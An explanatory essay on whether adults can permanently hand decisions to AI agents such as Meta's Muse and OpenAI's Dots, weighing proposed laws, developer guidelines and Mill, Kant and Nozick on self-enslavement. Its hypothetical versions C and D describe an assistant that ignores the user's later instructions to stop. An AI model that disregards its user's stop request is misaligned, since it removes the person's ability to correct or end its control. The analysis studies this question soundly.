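# Permanent delegation of decisions to AI systems: user autonomy, consent and paternalism

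## What permanent delegation to an AI system means

Permanent delegation to an AI system means giving it the authority to make decisions for you under terms that prevent you from taking that authority back. Some proposed rules would have an AI system refuse such a request even from a willing adult. Supporters argue that these rules protect people's control over their own lives. Critics reply that the rules take a choice away from adults who did not ask for protection. Much of the disagreement depends on the meaning of a few terms from moral philosophy and law, and of the word "permanent", which covers at least three different situations.

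### Delegation and today's personal agents

Delegation is a user's grant of authority to an AI system to decide or act for them. People have long delegated to one another in similar ways, as when a taxpayer lets an accountant prepare and file a return and settle dozens of small questions that the taxpayer never sees. A person who asks an assistant for the cheapest broadband contract and then signs it has taken advice, but telling the assistant to keep the household on the cheapest contract from now on is delegation. The distinction is less clear in practice, since someone who accepts every recommendation unread has handed over most of the decision without saying so.

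Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, describe AI agents in the terms social scientists use for brokers and real estate agents. The human is the principal, and the software acts on the principal's behalf with authority the principal has lent it. Komaitis and Chowdhury ask what exactly the user authorized, for how long, under what conditions, and whether anyone can check and revoke the permission. They also note that, unlike a human broker, an AI agent typically has a company that builds and manages it. A user who delegates to the agent also depends on that company, including for a stop button that works.

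Grants of this kind became a mass-market product on September 8, 2026, when Meta launched its agent Muse for adults in the United States. Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for the user. Meta says that once Muse has a goal, it "advances the work on its own" (quoted in Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure does not measure how much these people let Muse do.

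OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, agents that work inside ChatGPT. The feature had required a $100 plan, but on December 2 the company opened it to subscribers who pay $20 a month and to users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, within whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, presents them as assistants for "ongoing responsibilities", such as watching for increases in the household internet bill or for apartments within a budget.

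Both companies still require the user to approve every purchase. Muse shoppers must do so even if they have already connected the store and saved a payment method (GeekRadar, 2026, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*). A Dot pays through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November and which is now available to US subscribers on the $20 and $100 plans (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). OpenAI expects that users will eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", within limits on spending, category or period that they set in advance (quoted in Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI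 agents make purchases*).

None of this amounts to permanent delegation. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing dots*, has a section headed "You're always in control". But it also describes Dots as agents "built to handle everything", and a user who already leaves correspondence, shopping and planning to an agent is only a small step from asking it to take over the rest.

### What "permanent" can mean

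A delegation is revocable if the user can withdraw it at any time and the withdrawal takes effect. For example, when a bank customer cancels a standing order, the next payment does not go out. If the bank acknowledged the cancellation but kept making payments, the customer's right to cancel would be only nominal. Revocation applies only to future actions, so it does not reverse payments already made.

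In a permanent delegation, the user has no right to revoke because they agreed at the start that their later objections would not count. They might still be able to stop the agent, for example by cancelling the bank card it pays with. For the delegation to be permanent in practice, the company behind the assistant would have to disregard the user's instruction to stop, and banks and shops probably would too. Third parties do not always accept an agent's authority, even when the user wants them to. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines has announced it will block them from booking tickets.

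A delegation is permanent in practice when the user is still allowed to take it back but no longer can, because they lack the skill, knowledge, will or working controls to do so. This can happen without any change to the terms of the delegation. For example, someone whose spouse has run the household finances for thirty years is free to ask for them back at any time, but may not know which accounts exist.

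There is some evidence that AI support can have this effect. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) reviews studies of people who rely on automated help at work. In one study, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do the tasks unaided. In another, students used an AI tool to review each other's work, and their comments became shorter and more generic once the tool was removed. The professionals' findings were self-reported, and the student experiment, as Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge, did not look at long-term effects. Both groups also still made the final decisions. A user who has stopped deciding altogether gets even less practice and could well lose more skill, though neither study measures this.

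Even a user who has kept the skill to step in has to notice when to do so. Buijsman and colleagues argue that this is difficult because AI systems rarely give any sign that a particular output is unreliable. Unlike a crack in a shovel handle, a flaw in a recommendation is usually not visible. The market can also prevent users from ending the delegation. Komaitis and Chowdhury worry about users who cannot leave an agent because it has become their gateway to the internet.

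Finally, a single delegated act can be impossible to undo, even when the delegation itself is revocable. Suppose an assistant sends a resignation letter to the user's employer. Even if the user switches the assistant off a minute later, the employer has still read the letter. Purchases are often easier to undo. According to Constantin, people who pay through ChatGPT Wallet keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, and each approval creates a record of what they allowed the agent to buy.

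Whether a user can revoke a delegation is separate from whether the acts taken under it can be reversed. An assistant with revocable authority could sell a user's house in one afternoon, so a rule guaranteeing that the user can revoke the delegation does not prevent the sale. A rule that requires confirmation before every large sale would still let users be locked for life into delegating smaller matters, such as the choice of lunch, even though hardly any of those decisions would be worth reversing.

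### Ana's request

Consider Ana, a healthy adult who finds choosing exhausting and believes, with some reason, that her AI assistant makes better decisions than she does. She asks it to make her decisions from now on and to ignore any later request from her to stop. The request can take four forms.

| Version | What the assistant decides | When Ana can take the authority back |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everything | At any time |
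| B | Everything | After one year |
| C | Her money only | Never |
| D | Everything | Never |

Under Version A, Ana gets only the first half of her request: the assistant runs her life until she tells it to stop. Its scope is close to what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised in an August 2026 essay that Ortutay quotes: an agent that works around the clock on a person's relationships, health, career and finances. Version A can still become permanent in practice. After ten years Ana may have forgotten how to budget or argue with a landlord, and her right to stop the assistant may be worth little to her. She could still ask a friend to help her relearn these things, and no agreement declaring her wishes void would stand in the friend's way.

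Version B is not permanent, since it lapses by itself after a year. Until then, her "stop" has no more effect than it does in D. People do sometimes restrict their own later choices on purpose, as when a gambler asks a casino to bar them, and philosophers call this self-binding. Comparing B with D helps show whether an argument against D is about locks in general or only about how long they last, because an argument against locks in general must apply to B as well.

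Version C formally covers only Ana's spending, but lifelong control of it gives the assistant a say in most of what she could want to do. Money pays for the rent, an evening course, a train ticket to a sister's house, and the lawyer who might challenge the arrangement. Ana remains free to choose her friends and her opinions. How narrow Version C is depends on whether it leaves her an allowance, which is unclear from the description.

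Taken literally, Version D covers every decision, including whether Ana has an operation and whom she marries. She might still make some decisions, because the assistant could choose to hand them back to her, but she could not insist that it do so.

We should suppose that the assistant is competent and faithful to Ana's interests. If it wasted her savings or served its maker, C and D would be easy to object to, but the objection would weaken as the technology improved. The harder question is whether anything is wrong with D when the assistant decides well.

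### Autonomy, consent and paternalism

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. Buijsman and colleagues divide it into two conditions that philosophers widely accept, competency and authenticity. Competency means having the mental abilities needed for practical reasoning, such as memory, planning and self-control. Authenticity requires that a person's motives and values are their own and do not come from distortion or illegitimate outside influence. Someone who gives up meat after thinking about how farms treat animals, and who can plan meals accordingly, meets both conditions, but they would fall short on authenticity if they did it only because a partner mocked them for eating meat.

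A person can be autonomous in this sense without making every decision personally. Ana may care more about time with her children than about comparing insurance policies, and version A serves that value. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a programmer who loses some ability to write code alone but produces better code with an AI system's help. They think this loss may be unproblematic, and they regard losing control over one's decisions and values as much more serious. They also distinguish autonomy within one domain from global autonomy, which is a person's overall level of autonomy across all parts of life. C removes Ana's self-government in one large domain, and D removes it in every domain. D is puzzling because her request for it could itself be autonomous, since she may have thought it through clearly and it may express what she values.

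Ana's request also looks like consent. Consent ordinarily makes it permissible to do things to people that would otherwise wrong them, but only if it is valid, meaning informed, voluntary and competent. A patient validly consents to a knee operation if the surgeon has explained the risks, nobody has pressured her, and her mind is clear when she signs. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Ana would be uninformed if she believed that version D contained an emergency exit. Her consent would not be voluntary if an employer had made the arrangement a condition of her job, and she would probably not be competent to give it during a manic episode. Competence also depends on the decision, since a person may be able to choose a phone plan but unable, in the same week, to weigh the sale of a home.

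Paternalism is interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. Soft paternalism interferes only when the choice is not informed or not voluntary. A shop assistant practices it by stopping a customer with a nut allergy who has misread the label on a packet of cookies; if the customer turns out to know about the nuts and wants the cookies for a neighbor, the sale goes ahead. Hard paternalism interferes with an informed and voluntary choice. The usual example is the seat-belt law, which fines a driver who understands the risk perfectly well and prefers to take it. (Such laws have other purposes too, including lower costs for public hospitals, and to that extent they are not paternalistic.)

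If a company explained version D to Ana, made her wait a month and then accepted her request, it would have gone no further than soft paternalism. If it refused D to every customer, however well informed, for the customer's own good, it could be accused of hard paternalism. That accusation would not apply if the company refused in order to protect Ana's children, or to keep any company from gaining lifelong control over people.

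An inalienable right is one that its holder cannot give away or sell, even willingly. In most democracies, for example, citizens may choose not to vote, but a contract to sell a vote has no force, whatever the price and however well both parties understood it. The term restricts only what the holder can do with the right, so a state may still take it away, as several countries do with prisoners' votes. The best-known argument that personal liberty is inalienable is John Stuart Mill's claim in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can be free to sell themselves into slavery.

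If Ana's authority over her own life is inalienable, D is void even when her consent meets every condition. C is probably void too, unless a person can permanently give up control over money. A is still valid because she only lends her authority. B is difficult to classify, since a year without a way out could count as lending her authority for a long time or giving it up for a short one. People who hold that the right is inalienable can accept that Ana has judged her interests correctly and would be happier under D, but still deny that she has the power to bring it about.

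## Proposed rules that limit what users can hand over

Legislators, researchers and AI companies have written texts that bear on how much a user can hand over to an AI system. There are three types of possible rules. A refusal rule requires the AI system to turn down certain grants of authority. A revocability rule allows the grant but guarantees that the user can withdraw it at any time. A reserved-decision rule requires the user to make certain decisions personally, even if they would consent to delegating them.

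The types of rule would treat Ana's version D differently. In that version, the assistant decides everything and she can never take the authority back. Under a refusal rule, the assistant would decline her request. Under a revocability rule, it could start immediately, but her promise not to interfere would not bind her, so she would in effect have version A. A reserved-decision rule could stop the assistant from agreeing to surgery for her, even under version A. If that were the only rule, though, she could still permanently hand over every decision not on the list.

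Any of these rules may be non-waivable, meaning it stays in force even if the person it protects agrees to give it up. This matters a great deal in Ana's case, because someone willing to sign away control of her life would readily sign a waiver too.

### The AI AGENT Act

The most detailed revocability rule is in the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Mark Warner of Virginia. Warner released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21. The Senate record of the introduction lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analyzed it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

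The clauses discussed here come from the June draft. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the introduced bill includes the same right to delegate and the same non-waivable duties.

Warner's main aim is to increase competition. Large platforms can currently shut out independent agents, as Amazon does, and the draft would stop this in most cases. It covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Their users would have a right to appoint an agent to manage their purchases, posts, account settings and other online interactions, and the platform would have to admit the agent on the same terms as the user.

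This right applies only to a "custodial user agent", which must have the user's express authorization to deal with the platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The draft would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, 180 days to write rules that give users an easy way to revoke a delegation and promptly notify the platform. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only if the user had specifically authorized the transfer and could revoke it. After a user revokes consent, the platform "may" cut off the agent's access, but the draft does not require it to.

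The draft also gives the agent duties similar to a trustee's. The agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that the user can inspect. These duties cannot be waived or limited by contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent". *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, the summary from the office of the sponsor, Sen. Mark Warner, also rules out a waiver "by any mechanism". The FTC could remove a provider from its register for violations and, in setting fines, would count each affected user as a separate violation.

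Suppose a company built an agent for version D. Because Ana could not revoke its authority, it would not be a custodial user agent, and the company could not use the bill to get it onto Amazon. But the draft does not make it illegal to sell or use such an agent. The non-waivable duties bind only custodial user agents, so Ana would also lose the bill's protection against self-dealing and would have to rely on ordinary contract and consumer law.

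Versions B and C fail the definition because the user can't revoke them, though B fails only during its one-year lock. Version A is revocable, but an agent that decides "everything" may not count as "scope-limited".

The case is harder if an agent qualifies at the start and its user, Ana, then tells it to ignore her if she ever asks it to stop. The ban on waivers does not directly protect revocability, because revocability is part of the definition and not one of the agent's duties. But the agent has a duty not to act against the user's directions, and "stop" is a direction. Ana cannot waive that duty, so her later instruction would probably prevail, although the draft does not state which of two conflicting directions the agent must follow.

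The more an irrevocable agent needs the bill's right of access, the more pressure the bill would put on it. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not cover an agent that controls the user's browser and visits a platform "as" the user. Such an agent could try to get in without registering. The right of access also does not extend to smaller businesses, such as a local clinic or letting agency. The firm also notes that the bill leaves open when an agent's acts legally bind the user, so the parties might later dispute the validity of a purchase even if a registered agent made it.

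### Withdrawing consent in European law

The European Union already has a narrower revocability rule in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and binds organizations that decide how and why to process personal data. If an organization relies on a person's consent, Article 7(3) lets that person withdraw it at any time, even if they promised never to. Withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was, but it does not make earlier processing unlawful.

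An assistant that ran Ana's life would need her bank records, messages and medical history, so cutting off its data would come close to dismissing it. But a company may process ordinary personal data without consent if it needs the data to perform a contract with the customer, and Article 7(3) does not apply in that case. A contract alone is not enough for health data. The company would usually need Ana's explicit consent, which she could withdraw. The regulation also exempts purely personal activities, so it would probably not stop Ana from setting up an irrevocable agent for herself on her own computer.

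### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

A workshop paper published in September, Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, applies the idea of revocability to the delegation itself. Mateescu argues that the usual tests of trustworthy AI look at the system's properties, such as reliability and transparency, and miss the relationship between the system and the user who has given it authority. That relationship is legitimate, in Mateescu's view, only if it meets five conditions:

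- **Authorization:** the user decides which activities to hand over and can suspend, modify or revoke the authority.
- **Bounded scope:** the system's authority has clear limits, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted tasks.
- **Intelligible oversight:** the user can work out what the system did, on what authority and why.
- **Contestability:** the user can interrupt, revise or refuse what the system does.
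- **Preservation of practical capacities:** the user keeps enough understanding and practice to supervise the system and to exercise judgment.

Version D fails the conditions on authorization and contestability from the first day. Version A meets both but has no bounded scope, and it would also fail the condition on practical capacities if it became permanent in practice. That condition therefore goes further than the AI AGENT Act, whose revocability requirement covers only the terms of a delegation. Mateescu suggests that designers could meet the condition with periodic reviews and points at which the user must actively confirm a decision. Mateescu also applies the conditions to Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which can book restaurants and buy tickets in the background, and treats the long-term effect on users as an open question.

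The case for revocability rests partly on an analogy with organizations, where people who delegate a task do not permanently give up their authority over it. A board that appoints a manager, for example, can still dismiss the manager. But the analogy does not explain why an individual could not choose to give up more than a board would. Mateescu's other, stronger reason is that circumstances change, and if the user cannot revise the system's authority to match, the system may end up doing things the user no longer intends. Ana could reply that she wants her present intention to count and her later ones not to, so the argument still needs a reason to favor her later intentions.

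Mateescu's conditions are non-binding and are meant to help designers, auditors and regulators judge a system. Consent alone would not satisfy them, because a user could freely agree to an arrangement that meets only part of the first condition and none of the others.

### Decisions a person must make personally

Stefano Valente's *The Interposition Problem* (2026) proposes the clearest reserved-decision rule. It is a contribution to Futurium, the European Commission's online discussion platform, and presents Valente's own view, not Commission policy.

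Valente starts with a user who tells an agent to "handle my inbox for the week". Most of the work is routine, but the agent answers one urgent message with a reply that commits the user to a financial arrangement. The user authorized the agent but did not make that decision. Valente worries that as such cases add up, agents will make decisions that still officially count as people's own.

The proposal sorts actions by whether someone can undo them, how large their effects are, how far they express who the user is, and whether a human has time to review them. Actions that are fully irreversible and closely tied to the user's identity form a "non-delegable core". Valente's examples include ending an important relationship, making a medical decision with irreversible physical effects, and making a high-stakes public statement. An agent may not carry these out on its own, however capable it is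 and even if the user consents.

Valente wants the EU to write a minimum version of this core into its AI Act or the detailed rules made under it. The legal list would be somewhat shorter than the list of examples. It would cover legal and contractual commitments, irreversible medical decisions, public statements with serious legal or reputational consequences, and irrevocable financial transactions above a threshold. It would leave out personal relationships, so it would not stop an assistant from breaking off Ana's engagement. Users could add to the list but not shorten it.

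The list has two problems. The user sets the financial threshold, so Ana could set hers so high that no transaction ever reached it. Her consent would then still decide the matter, unless the law also fixed a maximum. The entry for contractual commitments, by contrast, covers too much. Buying a train ticket is a contract, so read literally, the entry would require the agent to get approval for every small purchase. Muse and Dots already work this way, but Valente warns elsewhere in the same piece that users who face constant approval requests start to approve them without reading. A workable list would probably have to separate major contracts from everyday ones.

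Article 22 of the GDPR, which is already in force, resembles a reserved-decision rule, but people can consent to the decisions it covers. It gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as when a lender's software rejects an online loan application with no human involved. The article makes exceptions for decisions that the person explicitly consents to, that a contract makes necessary, or that the law authorizes. Ana's explicit consent would therefore remove the main obstacle to handing over such decisions.

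Even then, a company that relies on consent or on a contract must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Ana could have a human intervene, but that human would work for the company and would not have to hand the decision back to her. It is also unclear how well the article fits an assistant that acts for the user, since its drafters were mainly thinking of organizations that make decisions about people.

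### Ohio's House Bill 469

Some press reports say an Ohio bill, House Bill 469, would bar AI systems from holding power of attorney, the legal authority to act for another person. FindLaw, a legal information site, lists power of attorney among the things the bill would forbid. Such a rule would directly affect Ana's request.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. It would void any marriage to an AI system and any appointment of one as a company officer, director or manager. It would also bar AI systems from owning property or holding title to financial accounts. The bill contains no ban on giving an AI system power of attorney, which neither its text nor the official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), mentions.

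The error may come from the sponsor's reasons for the bill. According to Fox News, Representative Thaddeus Claggett wants to keep AI from acquiring the legal powers of a spouse, such as power of attorney or the authority to make medical decisions. Voiding the marriage would keep an AI system from gaining these powers as a spouse but would not stop a user from granting them directly. The bill might still indirectly affect powers of attorney, because these normally name a person as the agent, and under the bill an AI system is not a person.

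Two less noticed clauses matter more for delegation. One attributes all assets that an AI system manages to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". If that person were the developer rather than Ana, a literal reading would attribute her savings to the company, which Claggett almost certainly does not intend. The other requires the owner of an AI system to keep proper oversight and control of it if its outputs could affect people's welfare or property. The definition of "owner" is broad enough to include anyone who exercises authority over the system. A user who gave up all control might therefore be negligent if the assistant then harmed someone else. That risk would give people a reason not to hand over everything, but the clause would not make the handover void.

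The bill has made little progress. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on November 13, 2025, when the trade group TechNet testified against it. In August 2026, the tracker on the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* page showed the bill still in a House committee. It will lapse at the end of December unless the legislature passes it.

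### What developers want their models to do

A refusal rule would most naturally appear in AI companies' documents on how their models should behave. These documents affect what an assistant would do if Ana made her request today, but they are not laws and users cannot enforce them.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, sets out the values that Anthropic trains its Claude models on. It says that Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", and it describes many forms of paternalism as disrespectful. Claude should also care about the user's long-term wellbeing and should not encourage excessive reliance on itself. Reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection" is acceptable. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

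This test gives Ana a good argument for version A, since she has thought about how much she dislikes making decisions and could keep checking whether she still approves. It is harder to apply to version D. If Ana reconsidered after five years and no longer endorsed the arrangement, her new view would change nothing, because she had agreed in advance that it would not count. The test is meant to protect people from unhealthy dependence, and it would do little for Ana if it were read as covering only whether she endorses D, after careful thought, when she signs.

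The constitution has no rule that settles this. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules and keeps only a short list of things that Claude must never do. Its guidance on irreversible actions is that Claude should take special care before a destructive step in autonomous work, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay at that point. That guidance would apply to the sale of Ana's house, but it concerns single acts, not how long a delegation lasts.

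OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it wants models to follow a "chain of command" made up of the Model Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". Respect for autonomy could favor Ana's original request, but her later request to stop is also a user instruction. Under the 2025 editions of the Model Spec, a user's later message supersedes an earlier one that conflicts with it, so Ana's "stop" would prevail and her attempt to bind herself would fail without anyone having to refuse it.

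The September 2025 edition went further for long-running work by agents. It requires the user and the model to agree on the scope of the work and on a point at which the model will stop unless the user renews its permission. This rule is hard to reconcile with version D, in which nobody would ever ask Ana for a renewal. The rule would permit version A if she renewed it every month for the rest of her life.

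### Human choice and irreversible loss of control

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains both of the ideas that conflict in Ana's case. One of its principles is that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Another is that AI development must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". More than 900 people have signed the declaration, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

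The signatories' principle about irreversible loss, headed "Avoid Societal Lock-In", concerns humanity's options. It may not stop Ana from irreversibly handing over her finances, because one woman's decision does not limit humanity's future, although the same decision by a billion people might. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic takes a similar position about society as a whole, saying it wants to avoid, for now, giving AI systems high-stakes power that could become irrevocable.

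Two other principles fit Ana's case better. One is that humans should have the "authority and capacity" to override AI systems, and the other is that AI systems should empower their users and not enfeeble them. If the authority to override belongs to each user, version D violates the first principle. If it belongs to people in general, a regulator or the company's engineers could hold it for her. The declaration does not specify which it means, or what should happen when a person freely chooses to give the authority up. It is a statement of principles with no legal force.

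### Does any text bar permanent delegation?

None of the laws or developer documents discussed here expressly forbids an AI system from accepting a permanent delegation from a willing adult. Valente's proposal comes closest to banning such delegation outright, even when the user consents, but it covers only certain decisions and is not law. The table shows how each text would apply to version D.

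| Text | Whom it binds | Effect on version D | Is consent a defense? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate AI AGENT Act | Large platforms, custodial user agents and their providers | No right of access to platforms, but no ban | No, for the agent's duties | Bill in Senate committee |
| GDPR, Article 7(3) | Organizations that process personal data | Ana can withdraw any consent to the use of her data | No | In force |
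| GDPR, Article 22 | The same organizations | Ana can ask for human intervention and contest decisions | Yes, with safeguards | In force |
| Ohio General Assembly H.B. 469 | AI owners, developers and manufacturers | No ban, but possible liability for lack of oversight | No, for marriages and company posts | Bill in Ohio House committee |
| Valente's non-delegable core | AI companies in the EU, if adopted | Ana must approve the listed decisions herself | No, except through the financial threshold | Individual proposal |
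| Mateescu's five conditions | Nobody | The delegation is not legitimate | No | Academic proposal |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Nobody | Unclear | Unclear | Open for signature |
| Claude's constitution by Askell and colleagues | Anthropic's general-access models | Left to the model's judgment | Partly, if Ana would endorse the reliance on reflection | In use |
| OpenAI Model Spec | OpenAI's models | Ana's later "stop" would prevail under the 2025 editions | Only until she changes her mind | In use |

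A company can decline to offer version D without needing a law, and the AI AGENT Act would not change this. It would give Ana a right to appoint an agent, but only one with limited and revocable authority, so she could not use the bill to demand an assistant that would ignore her.

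## Can a free person give up the freedom to decide?

Mateescu argued for revocability but gave no reason why Ana's later wish to stop should count for more than her present wish to bind herself. Philosophers have argued for centuries about a similar problem, whether people can sell themselves into slavery. Slavery has nearly always depended on force, but the voluntary case is useful because consent removes the most obvious objection, which makes it easier to see whether any others remain.

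*Inalienable Rights* (Ellerman, 2010) collects historical laws and arguments that treated slavery as a contract. Under Roman law, a free person over twenty could become a slave by agreeing to a sale and taking a share of the price. In the decade before the American Civil War, six states had laws that let a free Black person "voluntarily" become a slave, though it is doubtful how freely anyone in that position could choose.

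### Mill's argument against slavery contracts

John Stuart Mill's argument takes up one paragraph in the last chapter of *On Liberty*. Mill accepts that people should generally keep their agreements. He then defends an exception that he found in the law of England and most other countries he considered civilized, which treated a contract to become a slave as void. His reasoning can be set out in six steps:

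1. The reason for not interfering with a person's voluntary acts, except to protect others, is respect for that person's liberty.
2. A voluntary choice is evidence that the chooser finds the result desirable or at least endurable, and people generally do best when they pursue their own good in their own way.
3. A person who sells themselves into slavery gives up all use of their liberty after that single act.
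4. The sale therefore defeats the purpose that justified letting the person choose (from 1 and 3).
5. Slaves are not free to leave, so the fact that they stay is no evidence that they find their position endurable (from 2 and 3).
6. Conclusion: respect for freedom gives no reason to uphold the sale, and the law may treat it as void.

Mill sums this up by writing that it "is not freedom to be allowed to alienate his freedom".

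Step 5 applies well to version D, the permanent handover of every decision. The lock matters only on days when she wants to stop. If she stayed content for life, version A would have served her equally well. When she objects, the only evidence that the arrangement suits her is a request she made years ago, and her objection is newer evidence that it does not.

Her silence would not prove much either. Rousseau writes in *The Social Contract* (1762) that slaves lose everything in their chains, "even the desire of escaping from them".

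Ana could reply that there are other ways to tell whether D suits her. The assistant could track her health, savings and mood, which might all improve. Mill's second premise holds only "on the whole", and a person with an unusually good assistant may be an exception. But if good results are enough to justify overruling Ana, they would also justify overruling her neighbor, who never signed anything, so Ana's consent would no longer be what makes D acceptable.

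Mill's argument is weaker against version C, which covers only Ana's money. Step 3 is false for C because Ana would keep much of her liberty. Mill also says that people should be able to withdraw from perhaps every kind of contract except those about "money or money's worth". That exception seems to allow C, although C covers everything Ana will ever earn, while a loan or house sale involves a definite sum or asset. Mill believes his reasons apply far beyond slavery, but the only limit he gives is that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some restrictions on their freedom.

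Mill is also undecided about time limits, which matter for version B, the one-year lock. He cites the Prussian writer Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal relations or services should never bind anyone beyond a limited period. Mill thinks this is too simple, because other people may have built their lives around a promise. He still holds that their reliance should make little difference to the legal freedom to leave, though it can make leaving morally wrong. There is little such reliance in Ana's case, since the company would lose only a subscriber.

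### Other choices that nobody can undo

Mill's argument that giving up future liberty defeats the purpose of liberty seems to count against every irreversible choice. Sterilization and kidney donation both permanently rule out some future options. A climber who falls to her death loses all her future liberty, yet Mill would not let the state ban climbing. In the same chapter, he says that a person who knows a bridge is unsafe should generally be free to cross it.

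One reply is that these people lose options, while a slave loses the authority to decide. The kidney donor still decides what to do tomorrow, and nobody is overruling the dead climber. A slave still forms wishes, but someone else has a right to ignore them. Ana would be in a similar position under D. She might even have more options than before, since the assistant would manage her affairs well, but she would have no say in which ones it chose.

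This reply keeps Mill's conclusion but changes his premise. The objection to slavery is now that nobody should hold a permanent right to disregard another adult's will, a claim Mill does not argue for in his paragraph on slavery. Philosophers still disagree about how much that paragraph can support, and Archard's article *Freedom Not to be Free* (1990) is devoted to it.

In *Paternalism*, Dworkin lists the refusal to enforce contracts for perpetual servitude among laws with a paternalistic justification, and he accepts this one. In a passage that Andrew Sneddon quotes, Dworkin says the main reason for the refusal is to preserve the person's liberty to make future choices. He then builds a general principle of justified paternalism on that reason.

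But leaving Ana in charge is not always the best way to preserve her future choices. If she tends to gamble, an assistant with permanent control of her money could leave her with far more choices at seventy than she would have had on her own. The principle could then support version C, perhaps even for people who refuse it.

Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, defends Mill's general ban on paternalism against philosophers, including Dworkin, who had qualified it. The stricter the ban, the harder it is to justify an exception for slavery contracts on the ground that they harm the seller. Mill could avoid this conflict if the exception were not paternalistic. He says the law should treat the contract as void, which is different from punishing someone for signing it. A person could still serve the same master for life by choosing each morning to stay. On this reading, Ana could live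 under version A until she dies and would lose only the clause telling the assistant to ignore her.

### Rousseau and Kant on giving up personhood

Rousseau and Immanuel Kant both thought that a contract to give up all one's freedom contradicts itself, whatever its effects on the seller.

Rousseau argues that to renounce liberty is "to renounce being a man". A person with no freedom of will can't act morally or immorally, so giving up liberty means giving up duties as well as rights, and nothing could compensate for that loss. He adds that trading unlimited obedience for absolute authority is not a real exchange, because the master already owns everything the slave has and the slave has no right to demand anything in return.

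This last point seems weak against D, because Ana would get something valuable: good decisions and relief from making them. But she could not insist on getting it. If the assistant began to neglect her, she could not dismiss it, and it would decide whether she hired a lawyer. She would be bound for life and would depend on the assistant's continued good behavior. An outside body with the power to inspect the assistant and end the arrangement would answer much of this objection, though Ana herself still could not end it.

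Kant argues in *The Science of Right* (1797) that only a person can have a duty to keep a contract. Someone who gave up all their freedom would cease to be a person in this sense, so they would have no duty to keep the contract that made them a slave.

Kant's argument counts against D only if losing control over one's decisions amounts to losing one's status as a person. Ana would still think, speak and have legal protection against assault. Her position would be closer to that of a child with a guardian, and children are still persons. The argument would be stronger if she also lost the legal capacity to own property or appear in court.

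Kant's rules for ordinary servants are easier to apply. A contract of service must run for a definite period, never for life, and the work must be definite in kind and amount. Otherwise, a master could exhaust the servant's powers, as Kant says masters did to enslaved Black workers in the sugar islands. The servant also has a say in what counts as abuse. Version D breaks all these rules. Version C has a definite subject but no end date, and it gives Ana no say in whether the assistant is misusing its power.

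Kant also describes the contract of mandate, in which one person, the agent, carries out another's business in that person's place and name. The business still belongs to the other person. This is close to what Muse and Dots do, and to version A. Under D, the assistant would still act in Ana's name, but she could no longer give it instructions.

### Nozick and the right to sell oneself

The American libertarian Robert Nozick took the opposite view. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks whether a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery and answers, "I believe that it would" (quoted in Ellerman). In Nozick's theory, people may trade their rights over themselves, and a ban on selling all of those rights would restrict the seller's freedom.

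Another part of the book describes people selling shares in their rights, such as the right to decide whom they may buy services from, which countries' goods they may buy and which drugs they may take. Anyone who collected a majority of the shares in a person's rights would have authority over that person. In a guide to Nozick, Essential Scholars (2023) object to critics who read this story as a defense of selling oneself into slavery. They compare the sales to taking a job, which means trading away the right to watch television all day. But the line about slavery comes from a different part of the book, so their reply does not address it.

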